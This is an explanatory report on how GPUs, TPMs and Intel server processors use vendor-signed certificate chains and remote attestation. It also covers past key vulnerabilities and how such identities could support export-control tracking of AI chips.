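# Vendor-Signed Device Certificates in GPUs and Server CPUs, and Their Use for Chip Governance

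## What is a device certificate chain, and what does it prove?

A device certificate chain is a series of signed digital statements that links a physical chip to the company that made it. Many server processors and AI accelerators (the chips, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models) leave the factory with a unique secret number. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the chip, vouching for a public number that matches the secret one. Someone can then test remotely whether the chip holds the secret by checking its response against the certificate.

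Chipmakers built device certificate chains for their customers. A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company, for example, wants to know that the processor is real and runs the vendor's published firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) before it sends any patient records. Export-control officials want to know which AI chips exist and where they have gone. A proof of identity that travels with the chip looks useful to them too, but how useful depends on what it establishes.

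### Keys and signatures

A private key is a secret number. Computing a public key from it is easy, but working back from the public key to the private key is infeasible, so anyone may see the public key. A device identity key is a private key that is unique to one chip and stays inside it.

Such a key pair makes digital signatures possible. The holder of the private key *sk* computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts only if σ was made with *sk* and *m* is unchanged. The signer usually first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint.

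A valid signature by itself proves very little about hardware. Anyone with a laptop can generate a key pair and sign a statement claiming to be a data-centre GPU, and the signature will verify. The verifier still needs evidence linking the public key to a physical chip.

### Certificates and the chain

A certificate is a short file that binds a public key to a named subject and is signed by an issuer, called a certification authority. The usual format is X.509, which dates from 1988 and reached its third version in 1996. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets the rules for its use on the Internet. An X.509 certificate contains the subject's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number assigned by the issuer, and the dates on which the certificate's validity starts and ends.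 It may also contain extensions, which are extra fields that any organisation can define, and chip vendors use them for details of the hardware. The issuer's signature covers all of these fields, so certificates can safely pass through untrusted servers because any alteration would invalidate the signature.

The certificate format does not specify how much an issuer must check before it signs. Cooper and colleagues write that the issuer may demand technical proof that the subject holds the private key, or may accept the subject's claim to hold it. For a chip, the certificate's reliability depends on whether the manufacturer's factory process certifies only keys that are actually inside its chips.

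Manufacturers commonly use a root authority, whose key signs rarely, and one or more intermediate authorities below it, whose keys sign the certificates of individual devices. The root key is the most valuable one, and it is easier to protect than if it were in constant use signing millions of chip certificates. The root certificate is self-signed, which shows only that whoever made it held the matching private key. A verifier (the party or service checking the chain) therefore has to decide to trust the root certificate and get a copy by some reliable route. The leaf certificate, at the bottom of the chain, is for the key that signs the device's own statements.

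To check a chain of *n* certificates, C₁ to Cₙ, a verifier confirms that the root authority issued C₁, that Cₙ is the certificate in question, and that every certificate is valid at the time of the check. For every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1, the verifier also confirms that the subject of Cₓ is the issuer of Cₓ₊₁ and that the public key in Cₓ verifies the signature on Cₓ₊₁. A certificate extension marks whether the subject may issue certificates of its own. Without this extension, the owner of one genuine chip could in principle use that chip's key to sign certificates for many nonexistent chips.

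### Expiry and revocation

A website's certificate expires after some months and is then replaced. Such short lifetimes suit chips badly, since a chip may sit in a warehouse for a year and then run for ten. Cooper and colleagues allow for certificates with no sensible expiry date, such as one that binds a device's model and serial number to its public key for the device's whole life. Such a certificate gives the last second of the year 9999 as its end date. If the issuer stops tracking the certificate's status, it has to invalidate the chain higher up, for instance by revoking the certificate of the authority that signed it.

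An issuer revokes a certificate by publicly withdrawing it before its end date, typically because someone has or may have stolen the private key. Issuers usually announce a revocation in one of two ways.

One way to tell verifiers that a certificate has been withdrawn is a certificate revocation list. The issuer publishes a dated, signed list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates, hourly, daily or weekly, and verifiers fetch the latest edition. Any server can distribute the list because the signature protects it from tampering. A certificate withdrawn just after one edition doesn't appear on the list until the next. The issuer may remove an entry only after the certificate's end date has passed, so the entry for a certificate valid until 9999 is in effect permanent.

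The other method is an online status check. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines an exchange in which the verifier asks a service about a certificate and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier can learn of a revocation sooner this way, but it must be able to reach the service and must trust it. At a minimum, "good" means that no certificate with that serial number is currently revoked. According to the specification, it does not necessarily mean that the issuer ever issued one. Neither method therefore gives an authority a register of the chips that exist. Revocation changes which proofs a verifier will accept, but a chip with a revoked certificate keeps computing as before unless some other mechanism stops it.

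### Attestation and its roles

A certificate chain is public, so anyone who has seen one can send a copy. To confirm that it is communicating with the chip itself, a verifier needs the chip to use its private key. In attestation, the chip uses an attestation key to sign a report about its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. Depending on the design, the attestation key is either the device identity key itself or a separate key that the identity key certifies, which adds a link to the chain.

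The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for the parties involved. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device the "attester" and the contents of its report "evidence". In the hospital's case, the attester is the rented processor. The chipmaker is the "endorser" because it uses its certificates to vouch for the processor's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. It is usually also the "reference value provider", which publishes the values that good firmware should yield. The "verifier" compares the evidence with those values under a policy that the verifier's owner has written. The hospital is the "relying party", which receives the verifier's result and decides whether to send the records.

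One organisation can fill several of these roles. If a chipmaker endorses the chip, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, the hospital relies on that one company for the whole judgement. The hospital could instead run the verifier itself and rely on the chipmaker only for certificates and reference values.

The evidence consists mainly of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings, so any change to either gives a different value. In most designs, each layer of software measures the next before starting it. All of these checks depend on the root of trust, which is the hardware and fixed code at the bottom. No lower layer exists to measure the root of trust, so a verifier has to rely on the endorser's word that it works correctly.

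### Why the verifier sends a random number

Someone could save a valid signed report from a chip, replace the firmware or sell the chip, and replay the report for years. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the device includes the nonce in the data it signs. A report that contains the right nonce must have been created after the verifier chose that nonce.

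Timestamps would do the same job if the device had a clock that the verifier could trust, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments inside processors have no such clock. They also point out that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. If a server took its measurements when it started up three weeks ago and signs them today, the verifier gets a new signature on three-week-old values.

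### One check from start to finish

Put together, a generic check runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce *N*, for example 32 random bytes, and sends it to the machine.
2. The chip assembles a report from its measurements *M* and the nonce, computes σ = Sign(*sk*, (*M*, *N*)) with its attestation key, and returns the report, the signature and its certificate chain.
3. The verifier takes the public key from the leaf certificate, checks σ with it, and confirms that *N* is the number it sent.
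4. It uses the intermediate authority's public key to check the signature on the leaf certificate, and the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate's certificate.
5. It compares the root with the copy it already holds.
6. It checks the dates on the certificates and looks for revocations.
7. It compares *M* with the reference values and issues its result.

In a few minutes, a forger can create root, intermediate and leaf certificates in the chipmaker's name, with signatures that all verify. Only the fifth step, which compares the root with one obtained elsewhere, exposes this forgery.

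### Three claims that people run together

A successful check can support the claim that a chip is a genuine example of some model, that it is one particular chip, or that it runs approved firmware. Each claim needs different evidence, although people often group all three together as "verifying the hardware."

A verifier can conclude that a chip is genuine if its certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root and the key at the bottom of the chain produces a fresh signature. This conclusion holds as long as the factory certified only keys inside real chips and the key has not leaked since. The verifier does not need to know which chip it is checking. Signature schemes called direct anonymous attestation can convince a verifier that a device belongs to a large set of genuine ones while hiding which one it is.

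To identify one particular chip, the verifier needs a record to compare it with. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. The maker's certificate cannot be used to tell which laptops the company owns, so the company has to keep a list of its own devices, for instance by their public keys, and check each laptop against it. The company could use the list to recognise a device again a year later, and it would not need the maker's certificate to do so if it had recorded the keys itself under controlled conditions.

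A verifier checks whether a chip is running approved firmware by comparing the firmware's measurements, which are hashes, with the values allowed by the policy of the verifier's owner. A genuine chip running an old, vulnerable version passes every identity check but fails this one. Matching measurements are evidence only once the verifier has established whose key signed them, because a forged report can contain any hash.

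The hospital needs a genuine processor with good firmware and has little reason to care which unit it gets. A regulator who wants to count chips cares most about telling individual units apart. The regulator would also want to know who holds each chip and where it is, but none of the three claims covers that.

### Why a serial number is weaker

Chips and servers already have serial numbers, on stickers and in memory that software can read. A serial number is only information, and whoever has seen it can repeat it. A sticker can move to another box, and a modified driver (the software through which an operating system talks to a chip) can return whatever number its author chose. With a signed identity the chip shows its public key and its certificate to everyone and keeps back the private key, so a copy of everything the chip has ever sent will not help an impostor answer the next nonce. A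 certificate may well contain the chip's serial number, and in that case the number gains the protection of the signature. (The certificate's own serial number, the one that appears in revocation lists, is a different number.)

The advantage lasts only as long as the private key stays inside the device. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract it. The protections they list range from ordinary separation between programs to hardware that resists attempts to extract the key by opening the chip or disturbing its power supply. Protection against the owner matters more in export control, where the owner may be the smuggler, than in cloud computing, where the owner is usually a reputable company.

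Export rules depend on which chips are where, so governments and AI policy researchers care whether a chip is identified by a sticker or by a cryptographic signature. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The indictment, summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), describes warehouses stocked with non-working replicas. It alleges that before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove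 and reattach labels and serial-number stickers so that the replicas would pass. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). If an inspector had asked each server to sign a fresh nonce, the replicas would not have answered. A real chip could have answered, but that would not have shown where it was, since a network can carry the question and the reply across a border.

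## How did TPM chips give ordinary computers vendor-signed identities?

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security processor that stores keys and signs reports about its host computer. It may be a separate chip on the motherboard or a program running in a protected part of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specifications. Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Intel and AMD are among the companies that make TPMs.

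Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0, the current generation of the chip. PC makers ship something like 200 million Windows machines a year, which suggests that roughly a billion TPMs have shipped since then. The requirement put a TPM in nearly every new PC but did not create a public list of the chips' identities. AI accelerators number in the millions, so vendor-signed identities have already been tested in TPMs on far more devices than any register of AI chips would have to cover.

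### The endorsement key and its certificate

Every TPM 2.0 holds a large random number, called its seed, that never leaves the chip. The TPM derives its device identity key, called the endorsement key (EK), from this seed. It computes EK = KDF(seed, template), where KDF is a key derivation function and the template is a public description of the kind of key wanted. The same seed and template always give the same EK, so the chip can discard the EK to save memory and compute it again later. It can also derive several EKs from one seed, for different signature or encryption algorithms.

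The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024) lets the manufacturer either have the chip generate the seed or generate it at the factory and inject it. An injected seed has existed outside the chip, so the verifier must trust that the factory destroyed its copy. A field in the certificate can record which method the manufacturer used, but the profile advises against including the group of fields it belongs to.

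The EK certificate is an X.509 certificate that lists the TPM's manufacturer, model and original firmware version. The TPM maker or the computer maker usually issues it during production. Some makers use an outside certification authority. For example, GlobalSign signs the root certificates for most of the TPMs in STMicroelectronics' *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* (2025). A verifier that handles computers of many brands needs a collection of root certificates.

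For years, makers often left out the certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *Infrastructure CMC Profile for EK/Platform Certificate Enrollment for TPMv1.2 Specification*, written for the previous generation of chips, notes that people frequently assumed factories were issuing these certificates when often they were not. Someone can still issue one later, but must first verify that the key is in a genuine TPM, which is much easier on a production line than over a network. The group has since tightened its rules, and its specification for PC TPMs has required since 2020 that certificates be available for EKs based on elliptic curves, according to the group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026).

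### Why the endorsement key usually does not sign

If such a key signed the verifier's nonce directly, every service that checked the computer would see the same public key. Any two services could then compare records and tell that they were dealing with the same machine, and probably the same person. Intel had already faced this objection in 1999, when it gave the Pentium III a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel left the number out of later processors.

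The Trusted Computing Group responded by restricting the EK to decryption in TPM 1.2. TPM 2.0 allows an EK that signs, but the group advises against it in devices with a human user, such as laptops and phones. According to Parsec's *Key Attestation Parameters*, documentation for a software interface to security chips, the EKs that manufacturers certify are overwhelmingly decryption keys. Separate attestation keys do the signing, and the computer can create any number of them.

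This leaves the signing key uncertified, because the manufacturer's certificate covers only a key that cannot sign.

### Credential activation, step by step

In credential activation, an authority, which may be a company's own server or an outside service, uses the certified EK to test whether an uncertified attestation key is in the same TPM.

1. The computer asks its TPM to create an attestation key. It sends the authority a public description of the new key, along with the EK's public key and certificate.
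2. The authority checks the EK certificate up to a TPM maker's root. It also reads the description, which should show that the attestation key cannot leave the TPM and will not sign a report that outside software has made up.
3. The authority computes the attestation key's name, *N* = H(description), where H is a hash function. It picks a random secret *s* and encrypts *N* and *s* together with the EK's public key.
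4. The computer passes the encrypted message to the TPM, which decrypts it and looks for a key named *N*. If the key is there, the TPM outputs *s*. If not, the command fails.
5. The computer sends *s* back, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The tutorials *TPM2_MakeCredential()* and *TPM2_ActivateCredential()* describe the two commands behind steps 3 and 4. The second command provides all the security. An impostor who has copied a genuine EK certificate cannot decrypt the message because he lacks the private key. The owner of a genuine TPM who submits a key he made in ordinary software also fails, because his TPM can decrypt the message but contains no key with the submitted key's name. The name depends on the key's properties as well as its public number, so the exchange also proves that the key has "a specific set of properties", as Debian's *credential-activation.md*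 puts it. For example, an attestation key that its owner could export would have a different name.

### Hiding the permanent identifier

After activation, the services that check the computer see only the attestation key and its certificate. A user who doesn't want two services to link their activity can get a separate attestation key for each. But the authority has seen the EK alongside every attestation key it certified, so it can link all of those keys to the same computer. The user's privacy therefore depends on the authority deleting its records or keeping them private. Those records would be especially useful to a regulator who wants to track hardware.

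Group signatures, which include direct anonymous attestation, prevent the authority from knowing which device made a signature. Each device has its own private key, but one public key verifies signatures from the whole group. tpm2-software (2020), a tutorial from an open-source TPM project, describes Intel's version, EPID, which still allows revocation of a single member's key or the entire group. TPM 2.0 supports a related scheme.

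Using a certifying authority became the usual arrangement. Microsoft built it into Windows, where the Device Health Attestation service, which tells an employer whether a computer started up safely, can accept a certified attestation key as proof that the TPM is genuine. Group signatures were used mainly in Intel's own processors and seem to have been used little in TPMs. The tutorial mentions the TPM's version in one sentence and does not discuss it further. A company checking its own laptops already knows whose they are, so anonymity would add little and would require more complicated cryptography.

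The privacy objection largely does not apply in data centres. For servers, network switches and similar equipment, the Trusted Computing Group writes that "privacy is not a central concern and unique identification is of critical importance", and it allows these devices to use an EK that signs. A PC maker may let the owner replace the seed, for instance when refurbishing the machine, which destroys the old EK and makes its certificate useless. In a server or switch, however, the seed must be permanent, and the certificate should carry the year-9999 end date that means no expiry. AI servers belong to this second class, so a regulator who asked for permanent identifiers in them would be asking for something the industry's specification already calls for.

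### Tying a TPM to a particular machine

An EK certificate identifies a TPM, not the computer it is installed in. On some server motherboards, the TPM is a small plug-in module that a technician can move to another machine in a minute.

A platform certificate is meant to cover this. The computer's maker signs a statement that a specific machine contains a specific TPM or other root of trust, and describes the machine's components so that a buyer can check that nobody swapped parts on the way. The Trusted Computing Group updated the certificate's format in January 2026. The idea is as old as the EK certificate, and in both cases some factories never issued the certificates. A platform certificate also describes the machine as it left the factory, so someone has to issue a new one after a repair to keep the description accurate.

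A newer approach gives the machine its own keys inside the TPM. The engineering standard IEEE 802.1AR defines an initial device identity, or IDevID, which a device uses to authenticate itself on a network. The Trusted Computing Group added the initial attestation key, or IAK, which signs attestation reports. The maker of the server or switch creates both before shipping. The IDevID should last for the life of the product, according to Keylime's *IDevID and IAK*, documentation for an open-source attestation program. The maker can keep a list of the EK certificates of every TPM it has bought and check each request against it, to make sure it certifies only keys in its own products. This list is a small private register of devices that exists only because the maker needs it for production.

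Nvidia's switch trays are a current example. These are the units that carry data between GPUs in its rack-sized systems, and each arrives with an IAK in its TPM. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) sets out the chain:

| Level | Key | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia Identity Root | Nvidia (self-signed) |
| 2 | TPM Identity intermediate authority | Level 1 |
| 3 | Provisioning facility's intermediate authority | Level 2 |
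| 4 | Initial attestation key | Level 3 |
| Separate | Endorsement key | The TPM's manufacturer |

The TPM's maker certifies the endorsement key (EK) to show that the TPM is genuine, and Nvidia certifies the attestation key in the same chip to show that it belongs to one of Nvidia's trays. Nvidia kept the EK as a decryption key, although the specification allows the EK to sign in this kind of equipment. The GPUs have their own certificates, and verifying a tray does not prove which GPUs are plugged in.

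### ROCA and the cost of replacing weak keys

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their partners disclosed a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used type of public-key cryptography, from numbers that followed too regular a pattern. For common key lengths, someone who had only the public key could compute the private one. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual size in a TPM, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. Chips with government and industry security certifications had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

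The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, most of them outside TPMs, in products such as national identity cards, and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. In the full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), they estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Of the 41 laptop models with TPMs that they tested, ten produced weak keys. The sample is small, but it suggests that a sizeable share of business laptops were affected.

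Certificates for the weak keys went on verifying as before, and the repair was slow because new firmware did nothing for keys that the old firmware had made. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) laid out the order of work:

1. Install a Windows update that detects affected chips and switches to keys made in software.
2. Get a TPM firmware update from the computer's maker, if the maker offers one.
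3. Clear the TPM to erase the weak keys.
4. Enrol the machine again in every service that had relied on them.

Clearing a TPM without preparation could lock the owner out of encrypted data. Microsoft had seen no attacks when it issued the advisory.

Organisations that had issued certificates for TPM keys also had to revoke them. Microsoft supplied a script that listed the suspect certificates, so administrators could revoke them by serial number and issue new ones for keys generated in software. Administrators then had to clear old revocation lists from their computers, and Microsoft warned them to make sure nobody accidentally reinstated a revoked certificate.

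All of this concerned certificates that organisations had issued to their own machines. An EK certificate is harder to replace, because the manufacturer signs it and the chip has already been sold. It is less clear how many EKs were weak. According to Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the flaw affected only keys generated by the chip itself, so it would not have affected an EK that a factory generated outside the chip by a sound method and then injected. Microsoft told organisations to switch their health attestation to checking EK certificates directly, which suggests that it still trusted them.

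### TPM-FAIL and the flaws of 2026

In November 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL, a timing flaw in Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics. Both took slightly different amounts of time to compute certain elliptic-curve signatures, and an attacker could use the differences to recover the private key. There seems to be no public count of the affected machines, though a great many PCs had Intel's version. The flaw exposed only keys that sign, so the rule limiting EKs to decryption, which was adopted for privacy, also protected the permanent identity. If an attestation key leaked, the machine's owner could install the fix, create a new key and repeat credential activation.

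Some TPMs in the ST33TPHF2 family still lack a firmware fix for a weakness in elliptic-curve signing. For these chips, STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* include replacing a key after a fixed number of signatures. This is workable for an attestation key, but not for an identity meant to last for the life of the machine.

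In August 2026, credential activation itself proved vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) described two flaws in the code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPM makers to build on. An attacker with privileged access to a machine could get an authority to certify an attestation key that was not in the TPM, then use that key to forge reports. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) reports that one flaw was in every revision up to the 2025 one. AMD confirmed that its TPMs were affected, and the centre listed Intel's as affected too. The day after disclosure, the status of 31 of the 37 organisations on the centre's list was still unknown.

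A server's owner has privileged access by default, so requiring that access is no obstacle when the owner is a smuggler evading export controls.

Fixing a TPM usually requires an update from the TPM's maker and a way to install it, which the computer's maker provides. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that such updates are infrequent and hard to roll out at scale. Some chips let an owner return to the old firmware after updating, so the group advises verifiers to keep checking an updated TPM rather than trust it permanently.

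The newest TPM specifications include the firmware-limited EK, which offers a way to recover trust after such a flaw. The TPM's start-up code measures the firmware, combines the measurement with its own secret and derives an EK from the result. It then certifies that EK with a signing key that the manufacturer has vouched for. Patched firmware gets a new EK that the old firmware cannot access, and nobody has to send the chip back to the factory. Because the EK changes with every firmware update, anyone keeping a register of these chips would have to record each new EK or register the start-up code's signing key, which stays the same.

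## How does an Intel server processor prove its identity?

Intel's server processors have a signed identity that is separate from any TPM on the motherboard. Intel created it for SGX and TDX, two features that protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program set aside a region of memory, called an enclave, that the operating system and other software cannot read or alter. The processor measures the code in the enclave and can give it keys that no other code can get.

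Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud company rents out. Intel calls a protected virtual machine a trust domain. The server running it uses SGX enclaves to sign reports about it.

Many AI servers pair GPUs with Intel processors. The identity described here belongs to the processors, and the GPUs need certificates of their own.

### The Provisioning Certification Key

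The device identity key in Intel's design is the Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. It starts from a secret number, the Provisioning Root Key, in the processor's fuses, which are tiny elements that the factory sets once. Software cannot read the root key. An enclave can only ask the processor for a key computed from it, and the answer depends on which enclave is asking. Intel writes and signs a small one, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), and no other enclave can obtain the PCK. In outline,

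PCK = KDF(root key, hardware security versions, PCE signer, PCE security version)

where KDF is a key derivation function, as in a TPM's endorsement key.

The security versions are numbers that Intel raises when it fixes a flaw in a component, such as the microcode. Microcode is updatable code that a processor uses to carry out instructions. Together, the numbers describe the level of the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and firmware that must work correctly for the machine to be secure.

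A processor therefore has a different PCK for each TCB level. Suppose Intel fixes a microcode flaw and the level rises from 5 to 6. A patched processor can compute the keys for levels 5 and 6, but an unpatched one can compute only the level 5 key. Intel (2023) writes in its specification of the TDX attestation software that a signature with the PCK for a given level proves the machine is at that level or higher. A patched machine can still look unpatched, because it may keep using an old certificate until its operator fetches the new one.

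To certify a key, a device usually has to send its public key to the authority. Intel can skip this step for a single-socket processor because it keeps a copy of every Provisioning Root Key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel derives the PCK from its own copy and issues the certificate, so the private key never has to leave the chip.

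However, Intel can also compute the private key, because it deliberately keeps a copy of each processor's root provisioning key. A factory that injects a TPM's seed, by contrast, should then destroy its copy. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation for a system that computes on confidential data, notes that Intel knows each root key in order to support attestation. A verifier therefore relies on Intel to protect these keys and never use them to impersonate a chip. Each processor also has a second secret, the Sealing Root Key, for encrypting stored data, but Johnson and colleagues mention Intel having a copy of only the provisioning key.

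### The certificate hierarchy

One root certificate covers both SGX and TDX, although its name mentions only SGX. Intel (2020) sets out the hierarchy in its certificate profile:

| Certificate | Signed by | Valid for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX Root CA | Itself | Until the end of 2049 | Signs the authorities below it |
| PCK Platform CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Signs PCK certificates for multi-socket machines |
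| PCK Processor CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Signs PCK certificates for single-socket machines |
| PCK certificate | Platform CA or Processor CA | About 7 years | Vouches for one machine's PCK at one TCB level |
| TCB Signing | Root CA | About 7 years | Signs Intel's lists of current security versions |

"CA" stands for certification authority, and a socket is the place on a motherboard that holds one processor. The PCK certificate includes an extension that bars its subject from issuing certificates.

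Which of the two intermediate authorities a machine uses depends more on its processor's product line than on how many processors it has. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX servers, requires any machine with Xeon Scalable processors, Intel's main server line, to go through the multi-socket procedure even if it has only one processor. The Processor CA serves smaller servers, such as those with the Xeon E.

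### What a PCK certificate contains

Every PCK certificate has the same subject name, "Intel SGX PCK Certificate". The details that tell machines apart are in extensions that Intel defined.

| Field | Size | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) | 16 bytes | One processor, or one set of processors that share keys |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | The type of processor: family, model, revision, platform type and any custom version |
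| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | The version of the PCE that produced the PPID and the PCK |
| Component security versions | 16 numbers | The patch level of each of 16 parts of the TCB |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | The processor's overall security version |
| PCESVN | 2 bytes | The security version of the PCE |
| SGX type | One value | Standard or scalable (multi-socket) design |
| Platform instance ID | 16 bytes | One set of shared keys on a multi-socket machine, from their creation until the owner erases them |

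Certificates from the Platform CA also record whether the owner can add processors later, whether Intel stores the machine's shared keys, and whether each processor core runs more than one thread at a time.

Identical servers would share an FMSPC, but each would have a different PPID, which makes the PPID the closest thing in the certificate to a hardware serial number. The PPID doesn't depend on the TCB level, so it stays the same when an update changes the PCK. The certificate has no field for the buyer or location.

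### Registering a multi-socket machine

A server with two processors moves running programs between them. Each processor has its own root key, so an enclave that requested a key on one processor and later on the other would get two different keys. Intel solved this with keys that all the processors in a machine share. The machine creates them at random after assembly, so Intel cannot compute them from its records and the operator has to register the machine.

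Intel describes the procedure in its guide to attestation on multi-package platforms ("package" is its word for one physical processor):

1. At the first start-up, the processors check one another's settings and generate random platform keys.
2. Each processor encrypts a copy of the platform keys with its own hardware key. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, saves these copies for later start-ups.
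3. The microcode assembles a platform manifest. It contains information about every processor, a signature from each, and the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them.
4. The operator sends the manifest to Intel.
5. The registration service looks up every processor in a database of the certificates that Intel has issued for individual chips. It checks the signatures, looks for revocations and confirms that the processors can work together.
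6. If everything passes, Intel records the machine, computes its PCK from the platform keys and issues the certificate.

The database in step 5 is already a manufacturer's register of chips, at least for processors built for this scheme. It holds certificates for keys that each processor derives from its own hardware secret, so Intel can still recognise an individual chip even though the public PCK certificate describes the whole machine.

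An operator can register a platform with Intel directly or indirectly. In direct registration, Intel stores the encrypted platform keys, and anyone who later requests a PCK certificate needs to supply only the PPID. In indirect registration, Intel discards the keys after making the certificate and keeps only information about the platform. The operator must save the manifest and send it with every later request. The retrieval tool can read the manifest only once, so an operator who loses the file has to reset the machine's keys and register again.

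The server does not need an Internet connection to register. Its operator can copy the manifest to another computer, register from there and bring the certificate back. Intel would then learn that the machine exists, but could not tell from the connection where it is. Registration is also optional. SGX works without it, but an unregistered machine cannot attest to anyone outside itself.

### Adding, removing and resetting processors

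When an operator adds a second processor to a registered server, the BIOS finds that the new processor has no encrypted copy of the platform keys and starts the machine with SGX switched off. It also prepares a request identifying the new processor, which the operator's software sends to Intel. If the processor is in Intel's database, is still in good standing and is compatible with the machine, Intel returns a signed platform membership certificate. After another restart, the microcode checks this certificate and a signature from the new processor, then shares the existing platform keys with that processor. The machine keeps its PCK and PPID.

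This procedure needs a reply from Intel, which makes it awkward in data centres that keep servers off the Internet, and the tool that collects manifests offline doesn't support it. An operator can instead choose "SGX Factory Reset" in the BIOS menu, which erases the platform keys. The processors generate new keys at the next start-up, and the operator then registers the machine as if it were new. The reset is also useful when a server changes owners.

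Removing a processor, or swapping the positions of two, does not change the server's certificate. No field in the certificate gives the number of processors, so it does not show when a server that registered with two processors now has one.

The reset matters more for tracking hardware. A multi-socket machine's PPID comes from its platform keys, so new keys change both the PPID and the platform instance ID. An owner can therefore give the same processors a new public identity from a menu. Intel could link the old identity to the new one if it has kept a record of which processors appeared in each manifest, but an outsider with only the two certificates could not.

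### How the machine produces a quote

The PCK does not sign reports about customers' virtual machines. A second Intel-signed enclave, the quoting enclave, does so with an attestation key that it generates itself. First the PCK has to vouch for this key:

1. The quoting enclave creates an elliptic-curve key pair and puts a hash of the public key in a report about itself.
2. The processor adds an authentication code to the report, which only the PCE on the same machine can check.
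3. The PCE checks the code and the hash, derives the PCK and signs the report with it.

The signed report serves as a certificate for the attestation key, although it isn't in X.509 format. The attestation key never leaves the quoting enclave, and neither the machine's operator nor Intel chooses it.

A trust domain can now request a quote, Intel's name for a signed attestation report, and supply data to include in it, typically the verifier's nonce. The TDX module, the Intel software that manages trust domains, collects measurements of the trust domain, and the processor adds measurements of the module. The quoting enclave confirms that the resulting report comes from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key. The quote also includes the attestation key's public half, the PCK's signature and the PCK certificate.

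TDX attestation thus depends on SGX throughout. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on protected virtual machines in data centres, describes the root of trust for TDX as resting on SGX enclaves, the PCK and Intel's certification service. An operator who switches off SGX cannot produce TDX quotes in the standard way.

### Checking one quote

Suppose a hospital has rented a trust domain and received its quote. Intel supplies a verification library, which starts with the certificates. The reasoning is easier to follow from the quote upwards:

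1. **The quote's signature.** The library checks it with the attestation key's public half. This shows that the measurements and the nonce are as the holder of that key signed them.
2. **The attestation key.** The library hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the quoting enclave's report. It also compares the measurement of the quoting enclave with the value that Intel publishes, because some other enclave might leak its key or sign anything the operator wanted.
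3. **The PCK's signature.** The public key in the PCK certificate must verify the signature on the quoting enclave's report.
4. **The chain.** The Platform CA or Processor CA must have signed the PCK certificate, and Intel's root must have signed that authority's certificate. The hospital needs its own trusted copy of the root.
5. **The revocation lists.** Intel publishes one list for the root and one for each of the two intermediate authorities. The library looks for the PCK certificate on the list from the authority that issued it, and for the certificates higher up on the root's list.
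6. **The TCB information.** For each type of processor, Intel publishes a signed file of security versions and their status. The library uses the FMSPC to find the right file, then compares it with the versions in the PCK certificate and the quote.
7. **The status.** The library reports how the machine's TCB level compares with the one that Intel currently requires.

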